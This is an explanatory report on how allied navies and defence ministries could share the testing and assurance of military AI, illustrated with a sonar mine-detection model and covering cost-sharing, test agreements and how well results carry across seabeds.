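# How allies share the testing and assurance of military AI

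## What military AI assurance is and which allies cooperate on it

Military AI assurance means building justified confidence that a military system using artificial intelligence will behave acceptably in its intended use. It starts during design and continues for as long as a force operates the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within a defined scope and throughout its life, "without introducing unacceptable risks". Nobody can show that such a system carries no risk, so the dispute is always over how much risk remains and whether the people responsible will accept it.

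An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle, sensor or headquarters tool in which a trained model does part of the work. In mine hunting at sea, for example, an underwater drone carries a side-scan sonar, which sends out pulses of sound to both sides and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. A mine on the bottom reflects sound strongly and blocks the sound behind it, so it appears as a bright spot with a shadow. Trained operators have traditionally searched these pictures by eye, which is slow. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that cuts the picture into small squares and uses a model to classify each square as background, a mine-like object or some other object on the bottom. A mine-like object may not be a mine, and identifying it and disposing of it are separate jobs that come afterwards.

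Suppose four allied navies want such a model. One has built it, using images that its own drones collected in its own waters. Its three partners have different drones, sonars and seabeds, and none of the four needs more than a handful of copies. Each navy wants good reason to trust the model before sending a ship through water where the model found nothing.

### Why a trained model is harder to test than ordinary software

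In ordinary software, programmers write the rules, so a tester can read them and work out which cases to try. Some older kinds of AI also follow written rules, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats them as "just software". In machine learning, developers show a model many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes a rule for what a mine looks like, for example, so a tester has no such rule to check. An image model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning that a tester could inspect.

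The inputs are also a problem, because no one can list every sonar picture that a drone might take. The seabed, marine growth, angle and speed all vary. Testers of any complex machine have to sample, and for most machines this works well. An aircraft that flies properly at two altitudes will very probably fly properly halfway between them, and where its behaviour changes abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, engineers can use physics to predict the change. The US Department of Defense points out that no such theory exists for most machine learning. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, a weakness engineers call brittleness, and failures may be scattered among the successes instead of lying at the edge of a known range. Test plans that infer results between sampled points therefore tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average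 and worst-case performance separately, and looking for the worst cases with a hostile search in which each result guides the choice of the next test.

A military AI model may change after it has been tested. If an enemy lays a new type of mine, for example, the navy retrains its model on pictures of the mine, and the result differs slightly from the model that the testers examined. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reported on a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that manages the US Navy's mine-recognition models. Updating a model for new mines could once take up to six months, and the supplier, Domino Data Lab, says that it has cut this to days. Its chief operating officer estimated that if drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic then had to find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz, the software could help the navy get ready in a week rather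 than a year. The navy did not immediately comment.

Fast retraining also requires fast testing, because the navy gains very little if retraining takes days and retesting takes months. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that binds British defence projects, requires tests of both old and new behaviour after every update. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. A model retrained to recognise Iranian mines might become worse at recognising Russian ones, and only repeating the old tests would reveal this.

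Some newer systems change even without retraining. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools and a memory to pursue a goal over many steps, accumulates material as it runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. It concludes that agents weaken all eight. Assuring the mine model is difficult, but much easier than assuring an agent.

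### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

People often use "testing" to cover several different jobs, some of which allies can share more easily than others. Richard and colleagues define testing as generating data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation as judging that data against stated criteria. If a drone passes over 100 dummy mines and the model flags 91, that is a test result. Deciding whether 91 is enough is evaluation, and four navies may well have four different thresholds.

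Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. The UK Ministry of Defence sums them up as "did we build it right" and "did we build the right thing". The mine model would pass verification and fail validation if it found the 95 per cent of mine-like objects its specification requires but raised so many false alarms that a tired crew started to ignore it.

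Military testers traditionally divide their work along similar lines. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specifications, and operational testing, which measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it in realistic conditions. An aircraft, for example, goes through both in that order before it enters service. The committee found that this sequence had worked for most weapons for seventy years but fails for AI, because a model needs repeated training and testing after it enters service.

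The last step is the fielding decision, in which a state decides whether to put the system into service. An authority outside the test organisation normally makes this decision, weighing the testers' findings together with operational need, cost and schedule. Two navies could therefore reach opposite decisions from identical results without either making a mistake. A navy that has to reopen a mined strait this month might accept a model that finds 91 per cent of mines, because the alternative is slower and puts more sailors at risk. A navy doing routine surveys in peacetime might wait for a better model.

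### The assurance case

A decision-maker cannot tell from test results alone what to believe about the system at sea. The usual way to close that gap is an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence that bears on them, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of such cases, describes the claims as a hierarchy in which concrete evidence supports the claims at the bottom, and these serve as evidence for the claims above them.

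The form long predates the current wave of military AI, and defence organisations have been adapting it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, that apply to autonomous systems with machine-learning components. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, discuss the assurance case for a large uncrewed demonstrator submarine.

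For the mine model, the top claim could be adapted from the one that Kapusta and colleagues propose for any AI system: as long as the navy uses the model within its scope, it will do the job the navy wants done and create no risk the navy finds unacceptable, throughout its service life. The scope needs to be specific, such as sandy and muddy seabeds in the home waters of the navy that built the model, with that navy's own drone and sonar. A small case might then rest on four lower claims, whose figures are invented for illustration.

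| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 95 in 100 mine-like objects | Its score on several hundred images that a separate team withheld from the developers | The images come from the same sonar, seabeds and mine types that the navy expects to meet |
| False alarms are few enough for a crew to check them all | Alarm counts from trials at sea | The crews had normal training and a normal workload |
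| Outside its scope, the model fails safely | Tests over rock and reef, and with a faulty sonar, in which the crew received a warning | A real mission is most likely to leave the scope in these ways |
| Updates do not make the model worse | Old and new tests, repeated after each retraining | The old tests still cover every mine type that matters to the navy |

Most of the difficulty lies in the right-hand column. Testers collect evidence from one version of a system, under particular conditions, at a limited number of points and with particular measures. Richard and colleagues argue that this evidence supports a claim about the system in service only to the extent that the version, conditions, points and measures match reality. They warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance.

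Suppose one of the partner navies has a rocky coast full of marine life. The developing navy's test score is still true, but the partner needs a claim about rocky seabeds, so the argument in the first row no longer holds. In a 2023 call for research, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, the US Navy stated that its underwater recognition software performed worse in coastal waters because developers had made it for uniform seabeds with little marine life. The partner can reuse the test results, but it has to rewrite the argument about seabeds and probably needs some new evidence.

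### Why niche capabilities are the hard case

A niche capability is a specialised military function that each ally needs in small numbers. Mine hunting is one, even for the largest navy in the alliance. Naval Today's *US Navy selects Thales for next-gen mine-hunting systems* (2026) reported a $53.9 million contract for two remote mine-hunting systems. Much of the testing of an AI model is the same whether a navy installs it on two drones or two hundred, so a small buyer spreads the cost over very few units.

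Testers are scarce as well. Discussing AI testing for the US Air Force, one speaker told the National Academies committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." The British directive of November 2024 stated that the ministry had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it takes specialist judgment to tell whether AI works as intended, and recommends that Britain grow a market of trusted assurance firms. People who understand machine learning, sonar and mine warfare are rarer still, and four navies would probably struggle to each keep a full team of them busy.

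The shortage of data may be the worst of the three problems. Pessanha Santos, Moura and colleagues (2024), some of them researchers at Portugal's military and naval academies, published one of the few open collections in *Side-scan sonar imaging data of underwater vehicles for mine detection*. Its 1,170 images show a total of 437 mine-like objects. *MSF-DETR*, a paper on finding small objects in sonar images, uses another public collection for its experiments. That one has 1,190 images, and only 129 of them show mines. Navies presumably hold more data, but they keep much of it secret.

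Kwon and colleagues trained their model on the Portuguese images, and it found about 91 per cent of the mine-like objects in the test, a good result for such a small collection. But the test consisted of only 86 small squares of seabed. If about half of them showed mine-like objects, the score is based on some 43 objects. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 78 to 96 per cent, which is probably too wide a range for a navy to use in planning a passage.

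Narrowing it takes many more mines. If a model's true detection rate is *p*, the probability that it finds *n* independent mines in a row is *p*ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at least 0.95, a tester needs the model to find every mine in a test of at least 59, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ falls below 0.05. For a rate of 0.99, the number is 299. The model must never have trained on the test images, and they must represent the waters in question, so a navy would need a new set for each kind of seabed. The second public collection has fewer than 299 mine images. The Portuguese one has enough, but setting 299 aside for a test would leave fewer than 140 mine-like objects for training. Four navies that pooled their images would be much better off, provided their sonars are similar enough and their security rules permit it.

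### The alliances

Four groupings matter most for this kind of cooperation. NATO is a defence alliance of 32 European and North American states. It writes common military standards so that its members' forces can operate together (interoperability), and has adopted shared principles for the responsible use of military AI. The European Union has 27 member states, 23 of them also in NATO, and pays for joint defence research and development through the European Defence Fund.

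The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They share intelligence under arrangements that date from the 1940s, so they have long practice in exchanging secret material. Their cyber security agencies also publish joint advice on protecting AI systems. AUKUS is a partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. It is best known for a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its second strand, Pillar II, covers advanced technology. Under Pillar II, the three countries have tried out shared AI models.

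The groupings' memberships overlap only partly. Britain and the United States belong to three of the groupings, and no state belongs to all four. If the navies of Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States wanted the mine model, no one grouping would include them all.

Membership also doesn't settle whether a state may rely on a partner's work. Under the British directive, when the armed forces want to use AI that another country developed, the responsible official must be satisfied that it meets British policy and must provide a statement that it does. A state may also run its own test, called an acceptance test, before relying on a system or on a partner's results. If all four navies did everything themselves, they would pay four times for much of the same work, and each would have too few images to do it well. But if three of them simply trusted the fourth, they would be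 sending ships into their own waters based on tests done in another country's waters. Allies therefore need to decide which parts of assurance they can share and which each state must do for itself.

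## What sharing saves and how allies split the bill

Some of the work of assuring an AI model costs about the same no matter how many navies use it. Someone has to collect and label test images, build a simulator, and decide how to run the tests and judge the results. Once this is done, another navy can use the results of that work at little extra cost. Each navy has to repeat the rest of the work because it has its own seabed, sonar and crews. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how much of the work is common and how much it costs to cooperate.

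### A simple cost model

In this illustrative model, a test set, simulator and method together cost 12 million, in any currency, and each of the four navies also spends 1 million on its own acceptance test. If each navy works alone, it pays 13 million, and the four pay 52 million in all.

Suppose they build one test set, simulator and method between them. Meetings, contracts, security approvals and incompatible data formats add 25 per cent, so the common work costs 15 million rather than 12 million. Each navy still pays 1 million for its acceptance test, and another 2 million for local tests checking that the common results hold in its own waters. The total is 15 million plus four times 3 million, or 27 million. If they split the common cost equally, each navy pays 6.75 million in all, roughly half what it would have paid alone.

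The least certain figure is the 2 million for local tests, because a navy can't know how well a partner's results carry over until it starts checking. Let *n* be the number of navies, *C* the cost of the common work without overhead, *h* the overhead as a fraction of *C*, and *x* the extra local testing cost per navy. Acceptance tests are left out because every navy pays for one either way. Sharing is cheaper when (1 + *h*)*C* + *nx* < *nC*, which rearranges to *x* < *C*(1 − (1 + *h*)/*n*). For the four navies, the limit is 12 × (1 − 1.25/4), or 8.25 million each. A navy could therefore spend more than two-thirds of the price of a new test set, simulator and method on local checks and still save money by sharing.

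| Navies | Total if each works alone | Total if they share | Cost per navy if they share | Break-even for extra local tests, per navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 million | 21 million | 10.5 million | 4.5 million |
| 3 | 39 million | 24 million | 8 million | 7 million |
| 4 | 52 million | 27 million | 6.75 million | 8.25 million |
| 8 | 104 million | 39 million | 4.9 million | 10.1 million |

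Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Going from four navies to eight saves each navy less than 2 million more, and that assumes the overhead stays at 25 per cent, which is optimistic with eight governments involved.

Sharing can also save the group money while leaving one member worse off. Suppose the navy with the rocky coast needs 10 million of extra local tests and the other three need 2 million each. The total comes to 35 million, compared with 52 million if all four worked alone. But if each navy pays for its own local tests and they split the common work equally, the rocky-coast navy pays 14.75 million, when it would have paid 13 million alone. The others can keep it in the group by charging it less for the common work. They can afford to, since each saves more than 6 million under the equal split.

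Splitting the bill by fleet size can drive out the largest member, even though it looks fairer than an equal split. In the original example, a navy would pay 13 million alone. If it joins, it still spends 3 million on its own tests, so it gains only if its share of the 15 million joint bill is below 10 million. If one navy has 20 drones and its three partners have two each, a split by drone charges the large navy about 11.5 million, so it does better alone. An equal split charges it only 3.75 million. Any split that all four would accept must keep each navy's share below 10 million, but they would have to bargain over the exact shares.

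Fleet size matters even more to whether a navy bothers to share. A navy with 10 drones spends 1.3 million per drone on assurance if it works alone, and 675,000 if it shares. With 1,000 drones, the figures are 13,000 and 6,750. If a drone costs 2 million, assurance adds 65 per cent to its price in the small fleet, or 34 per cent with sharing, and less than 1 per cent in the large fleet with or without sharing. The navy saves 6.25 million in total whatever its fleet size, but a buyer of 1,000 drones will hardly notice the saving and may prefer to keep full control of its testing.

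### What coordination costs in practice

The 25 per cent overhead is a guess, and the record of multinational weapons projects suggests that it could be much higher. Economists who study European aircraft projects, including Keith Hartley, often quote a rule of thumb that total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partner states. Two partners would then pay about 41 per cent more in total than one state working alone, and four would pay double. The rule is rough because nobody builds the same aircraft both alone and with partners, so every comparison relies on an estimate of what the alternative would have cost.

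Auditors have mostly complained about slow decisions. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), criticised the decision-making on a fighter that four governments bought together, which required them to agree. In *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (2013), Mark Lorell and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied aircraft that several American armed services shared. They concluded that these programmes had not saved money over the aircraft's lifetimes compared with separate ones. A single design had to satisfy customers who wanted different things, and the compromises cancelled out the savings.

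If the square-root rule held for the four navies, the common work would cost 24 million and the total would be 36 million. Sharing would still save 16 million, but the break-even cost of local tests would fall from 8.25 million to 6 million each. For two navies, sharing would save only about 3 million out of 26 million, and a year's delay could easily cancel that saving.

The overhead may be lower for testing than for aircraft, because partners in a test set don't have to agree on a single design or divide factory work among their countries. They can also combine images from four seabeds in one collection while each keeps its own. But they do have to agree on labels, formats and secrecy, which could take time. No government appears to have published what a shared test programme costs to coordinate, so the true figure could be above or below 25 per cent.

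The model does not account for time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned that updates to military AI may come "in hours and days, not months and years". He doubted that every update could go back to a central test facility in wartime, and suggested that units might need their own qualified testers. A common test set suits this well if each navy holds a copy and can run it without asking permission, but requiring four governments to approve every retest would cause delays.

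### The shortage of testers

Sharing also saves scarce testers, because four navies that each build their own test set need four teams. Harper reported in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* that even the Pentagon's AI office, when it was new, found it very hard to recruit people who knew both testing and AI.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin's study for the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that they stop building redundant ones. The same argument applies to four allied navies. Validation is the expensive part, because someone has to pay for the sea trials needed to check a shared simulator against real conditions. These checks matter because good results in simulation may not carry over. Wallin told the magazine about an AI pilot that comfortably beat a human in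 simulated dogfights. When engineers put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same manoeuvres that had looked promising in simulation.

The United States has meanwhile cut the office that oversees this kind of work. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. Reports of the cut vary because some use actual staff numbers and others use authorised posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous staff at 94 people, 82 of them civilians, so the order cut the headcount by about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that authorised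 civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both critics of the cuts, quoted the GAO's figures in a letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website and put the budget reduction at almost 80 per cent.

The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 to 173. That drop exaggerates the loss because the office merged some entries with others, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The gap in fast-track programmes is harder to dismiss. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office had only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes on its list in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them.

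GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Hegseth had justified the order as removing redundant functions that the law did not require, and the department expected to save over $300 million a year. Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 defence act by requiring a budget large enough for the office to do its legal duties. The cuts still stood in August 2026, and by then the office had also taken its public annual reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

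The cuts reduced the independent review of test results. They did not close any test ranges, because the armed services run the ranges and carry out the tests. An ally deciding whether to believe an American test report has good reason to want an independent review, since the office that does it has no stake in selling or fielding the weapon.

Weak testing also predates the cuts. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged the quality of testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar proportions to those of the previous nine years. Some tests fell short because ranges or instruments could not reproduce realistic conditions, and others because the tested system differed from the one troops would receive. The office rejected two planning documents that year, in both cases because the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations.

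### Free riding

Even if sharing saves each navy more than 6 million, a navy could save more by holding back, letting the others pay and then using their results. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), by Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, is the classic account of this problem. It treats deterrence, NATO's main product, as a public good, meaning that one ally's protection leaves no less for the rest and nobody can shut an ally out of it. Each ally therefore spends on defence until another dollar is no longer worth it to that ally, ignoring what the dollar would do for the others, so the alliance as a whole spends too little. The largest ally also bears more than its proportional share, because it has the most to protect and the small allies can rely on what it buys. Olson and Zeckhauser found this pattern in NATO's figures for 1964, when the larger economies tended to spend a larger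 share of their income on defence.

The same thing could happen to a test set. Suppose any ally could use the results for free and the common work cost 12 million. If the largest navy valued the results at 14 million and three small navies valued them at 4 million each, the largest would pay for everything and the small ones nothing. If the largest valued them at only 9 million, no navy would pay for the work alone, even though it would be worth 21 million to the four together.

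Later economists, notably Todd Sandler, argued that this account is too simple because defence spending produces several benefits at once. A frigate adds to the alliance's deterrence, but it also protects its owner's coast, and it can't patrol two coasts on the same day. The more of the benefit stays with the country that pays, the less that country gains by waiting for others. This joint-product model helps explain why the pattern of 1964 faded after NATO came to rely more on conventional forces in the late 1960s. Testing produces joint products too. Pictures of a navy's own seabed are mostly useful to that navy, so it will probably pay for them whatever its allies do. Free riding is likely to be worst for simulators and test methods, which are useful to every ally.

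The problem is also easier to solve for test results than for deterrence, because the owner of test results can withhold them. Economists call something a club good if many members can use it at once but the club can exclude people who don't pay. A streaming service works like this, and so can a library of test reports. In the cost model, an outsider would gain by paying anything up to 10 million for access, which gives the members strong bargaining power. They have even more with AI, because reports go out of date whenever someone retrains the model. A navy that obtained last year's report and then stopped paying would soon have evidence about a model that nobody uses any more.

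Allies can find it hard, though, to withhold test reports from a navy that hasn't paid. If a crisis breaks out and that navy has the only ships near a mined strait, the members will want those ships to have a working model and will probably hand over the report. The non-payer may anticipate this. A cleared channel is also a public good, because any ship can use it. A navy could skip both the testing and the mine hunting and sail through after its allies have cleared the mines, and withholding test reports wouldn't prevent that.

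### Specialisation and dependence

Allies can divide the work instead of splitting the cost. One navy might maintain the simulator while another runs a test site on a rocky coast and a third runs tests in cold water. Each would then need only a few kinds of specialist and would get better at its part through practice.

Allies already share other kinds of testing. The United States tests protective suits at Porton Down in England, where British scientists expose a moving, life-size mannequin fitted with sensors to real chemical warfare agents. British, Australian, German and Dutch troops test their own chemical and biological defences with American help, much of it at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Few places can handle such substances safely, so it makes sense to travel to them. In an example closer to mine hunting, the US military arranged to test ocean sensors and acoustic instruments from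 a Norwegian vessel, in three sea trials that make use of the particular properties of Norwegian waters, according to DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*.

The drawback of relying on a specialist ally is that it can stop doing the work. The American cuts of 2025 show how quickly this can happen. Hegseth's order also ended the support that DOT&E received from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that managed its central store of test data. According to GAO's findings in the U.S. Senate letter, staff then struggled to oversee programmes for about two months because they could not reach the data. A foreign navy should assume that it could lose access too, since a decision made elsewhere in the Pentagon cut off one of the Pentagon's own offices.

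In the cost model, a navy that shares pays 6.75 million, plus another 12 million if the partnership collapses and it has to build everything itself. As a rough guide, sharing is cheaper on average as long as the chance of collapse is below 52 per cent, since 6.75 + 12 × 0.52 is about 13, the cost in millions of not sharing. On money alone, a navy should accept even a fairly unreliable partner. The stronger objection is that building a test set and training a team might take a year or two, which is too long for a navy that loses its partner in a crisis. Keeping copies of the test images, and a few people who know how to use them, costs far less than a full programme and removes much of the danger.

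European governments may also differ in how they weigh dependence. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Stanley-Lockman (2021) warned that if joint testing with the United States became more expensive, EU states might invest in European facilities in the name of "strategic autonomy". They could build on existing capacity, since the European Defence Agency lists more than 100 test facilities across Europe.

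### The agreements, step by step

The best-documented agreements for sharing military tests centre on the United States. Before 2001, an ally that wanted to use an American test range generally had to buy the service through the foreign arms sales system, which suited testing poorly. DSCU (2024), the Pentagon's school for security cooperation, explains that arms sales mainly concern systems that American forces have already developed and fielded, whereas armaments cooperation starts with research and testing. Congress created a separate route in 2001, and DOT&E has run it since 2003 as the International Test and Evaluation Program.

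Two defence ministries begin by signing a memorandum that sets general terms for joint testing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for Test and Evaluation Program (TEP) Cooperation* (2004) with the Netherlands is typical. It covers how the two sides start, run and manage joint test activities, but doesn't commit either side to any particular test. In fiscal 2024 they extended it to 2034.

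They sign a project arrangement for that. According to DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation (IT&E) Program*, the arrangement has to settle which systems the partners will test, where and roughly when, which organisations are responsible for what, and the financial, legal and security terms. If the partners later want more tests of the same kind, they can add an annex instead of starting again.

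Projects come in four types. In a working group, the partners exchange test procedures and data. In an equipment transfer, one side lends the other instruments or software. In cooperative testing, the partners plan and run a test together. The most common type by far is reciprocal use of facilities, in which one country tests at another's site and pays for each use.

Paying per test requires no joint budget, which is a big political advantage. Stanley-Lockman points out that no other type of international agreement offers the Pentagon this flexibility, and suggests that allies could buy AI testing as a service while they wait for joint test centres, or instead of them. The standard form also allows multiple test periods over several years, which would suit a model that needs retesting after every update.

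How evenly allies share the cost depends on what the owner charges, however. If one of the four navies builds the test set, simulator and method for 12 million and charges its partners only the running cost of each extra test, it bears the entire 12 million itself. To split that evenly, it would have to charge each partner 3 million on top of the running costs. An owner might still accept the lower price if it expects to use its partners' facilities on the same terms, but a navy with nothing to offer in return should expect to pay more.

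Cooperative testing comes closest to the cost model, and its largest example is the F-35 fighter. Britain and the United States agreed to conduct the aircraft's initial operational testing together, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Amendment Number 1 to the JSF IOT&E MOU* added Italy and the Netherlands. A newer arrangement between the United States, Australia and Britain runs from October 2023 to October 2033. According to DOT&E, the arrangement's aims include removing redundant test costs, and the partners receive test reports. The F-35 is an easier case than mine hunting in one respect, because the partners fly much the same aircraft, while the four navies have different drones and sonars.

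The Multinational Test and Evaluation Program has the same members as the Five Eyes: Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. A member can test with two others under a single arrangement instead of negotiating separately with each.

Foreign Comparative Testing is an American fund that pays to test allies' products for possible American use, though it does not split the cost of a shared test. It is small, but over about 40 years 280 of its projects led to purchases. If an ally had built the mine model, the fund might pay for the US Navy to try it. The other partners would gain only if they could see the results.

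Reciprocal procurement memoranda make it easier for two countries to buy from each other's industries and do research together. Their annexes can cover quality control and the exchange of secret technical data. Each government still pays for its own purchases and testing. Stanley-Lockman notes that exceptions for national suppliers limit how much the memoranda help foreign companies compete for American contracts.

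| Instrument | Who is covered | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral test memoranda | The United States with Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and since 2024 with Japan | Depends on the project; visitors to a test site pay per use |
| Multinational Test and Evaluation Program | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, the United States | Depends on the project |
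| Transatlantic version of that programme | Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the United States | Depends on the project |
| Foreign Comparative Testing | Suppliers in allied and partner countries | The United States |
| Reciprocal procurement memoranda | The United States with 26 countries in 2021, including Japan and most large European allies | Each government pays for its own purchases |

### What has changed since 2021

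Stanley-Lockman's survey found that Australia and New Zealand were the only Indo-Pacific countries with a test agreement. Japan, South Korea and India would have needed new agreements to pay per test or exchange test data. Japan and the United States have since signed one, on 20 March 2024, which runs until March 2049 (DOT&E, 2024).

South Korea still has no agreement of this kind on the published lists. In 2021 it had a much narrower agreement with the United States, covering quality assurance. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that it was talking to more countries but did not name them, so South Korea may be among them.

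The five countries signed the transatlantic agreement in January 2021, about three years after talks began, according to DOT&E. The office said then that it was discussing whether to admit other NATO members. The survey, published in August 2021, described the agreement as still under negotiation.

Allies don't always use the agreements they sign. None of the 34 projects that DOT&E listed as in effect during fiscal 2025 involves Japan, and none brings together the European members of the transatlantic agreement. All four multinational projects on the list are among Five Eyes countries. Denmark, Finland, France and Sweden have had bilateral memoranda since at least 2021 but don't appear on the list.

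Of the 17 new agreements DOT&E counted on the same list that year, only four were new projects, going by their start dates. The other 13 seem to have been annexes and amendments to existing projects. The overhead seems to lie mainly in negotiating a memorandum, which can take years, whereas adding another test to a working project looks fairly routine. This is encouraging for AI, because models need repeated testing.

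Very little of the activity concerns AI so far. Of the 34 projects, 24 are for reciprocal use of facilities, and eight deal with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear defence. Only three concern autonomous vehicles. Germany and the United States have a working group on test instruments for robots, and the United States is lending Germany software and instruments to standardise its tests of robotic vehicles. Italy and the United States exchange test procedures for uncrewed vehicles, including armed ones. These projects share methods and tools, whose costs the cost model treats as common. None of the descriptions mentions a joint test of an AI model.

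Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States have most of the paperwork they would need to test the mine model together. All but the Netherlands could sign one arrangement under the Multinational Test and Evaluation Program. The Netherlands belongs to neither multinational agreement, so it would join through its own memorandum with the United States. The Dutch navy would then help pay for the project, but it could see the British and Australian results only if those governments agreed to release them.

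## When one ally's test results hold for another

Suppose those governments do agree, and the Dutch navy learns that the model found all 300 dummy mines in British and Australian trials. The result is a good guide to how the model will perform in Dutch waters only if the trial conditions were similar in the ways that affect the model. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a model and the conditions in which they use it. A navy that uses a partner's results nearly always faces some shift, and has to decide how far to trust them.

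### What has to match

For one navy's test results to hold for another, the sonar has to match, because a different frequency or resolution changes how a mine's echo and shadow look. The environment has to match too, including the depth, the seabed and whatever grows on it. The targets have to be similar, since a model that finds large cylinders may miss small, low mines. The software has to be the same version, with the same confidence threshold for raising an alarm. If the result depends on what people do with the alarms, the operators need similar training. The task also has to be the same. A navy surveying a route in peacetime might set the threshold high to avoid false alarms, while a navy clearing a strait would set it low and accept more of them.

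Testers of ordinary machines also try to match these conditions, but AI models are brittle, so the match has to be closer. In CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Chinese, European and Indian experts agree that test data should come from conditions as close as possible to real use, and that a force should search again for hazards before using a system in a new operational context.

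### How much accuracy models lose

Most of the studies below score a detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. The score is high if the detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. Stricter versions also require it to draw a tight box around each object, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

The closest published match to the mine model comes from the Polish Naval Academy. In *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition*, Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on sonar images from five missions. The images showed three full-size dummy mines, two of them low and round and the third a cylinder. The team kept two more missions, A and B, out of development for testing. All seven missions used the same sonar model and types of dummy, so a navy might reasonably have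 expected the results to carry over.

| Detector | Validation images from the first five missions | Mission A | Mission B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.568 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| YOLOX | 0.547 | 0.289 | 0.084 |
| RetinaNet | 0.537 | 0.098 | 0.033 |
| SSD | 0.508 | 0.614 | 0.065 |
| DETR | 0.497 | 0.330 | 0.060 |

The detector with the best validation score came last on mission A. SSD scored higher on mission A than in validation, but its score on mission B was about a tenth of its mission A score. A partner that saw only the mission A results would have chosen SSD and greatly overestimated how well it would do on mission B.

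Some of the gap comes from inflated validation scores. The team cut the sonar record into overlapping squares, so near-copies of the same picture could end up in both the training and validation sets. Mission A also has only 21 labelled appearances of the dummies, so its scores are imprecise. But Mission B has 251, and all five detectors did badly there too. The team could not tell which change caused the poor results, because depth, seabed, drone track and viewing angle all changed at once. The colour and brightness settings used to turn echoes into pictures may also have contributed.

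Larger models may perform better in unfamiliar regions. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, used a sharper type of sonar and images from three sea regions. They trained each model on two regions and tested it on the third, rotating through all three. Every model classified its training images almost perfectly. On the unseen regions, two small models from earlier research scored about 0.55 and 0.57, while the best large one reached about 0.90. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the team chose its training settings by their results on the same held-out regions. The task was also easier than the Polish one, since the models only had to classify small images that other software had already picked out.

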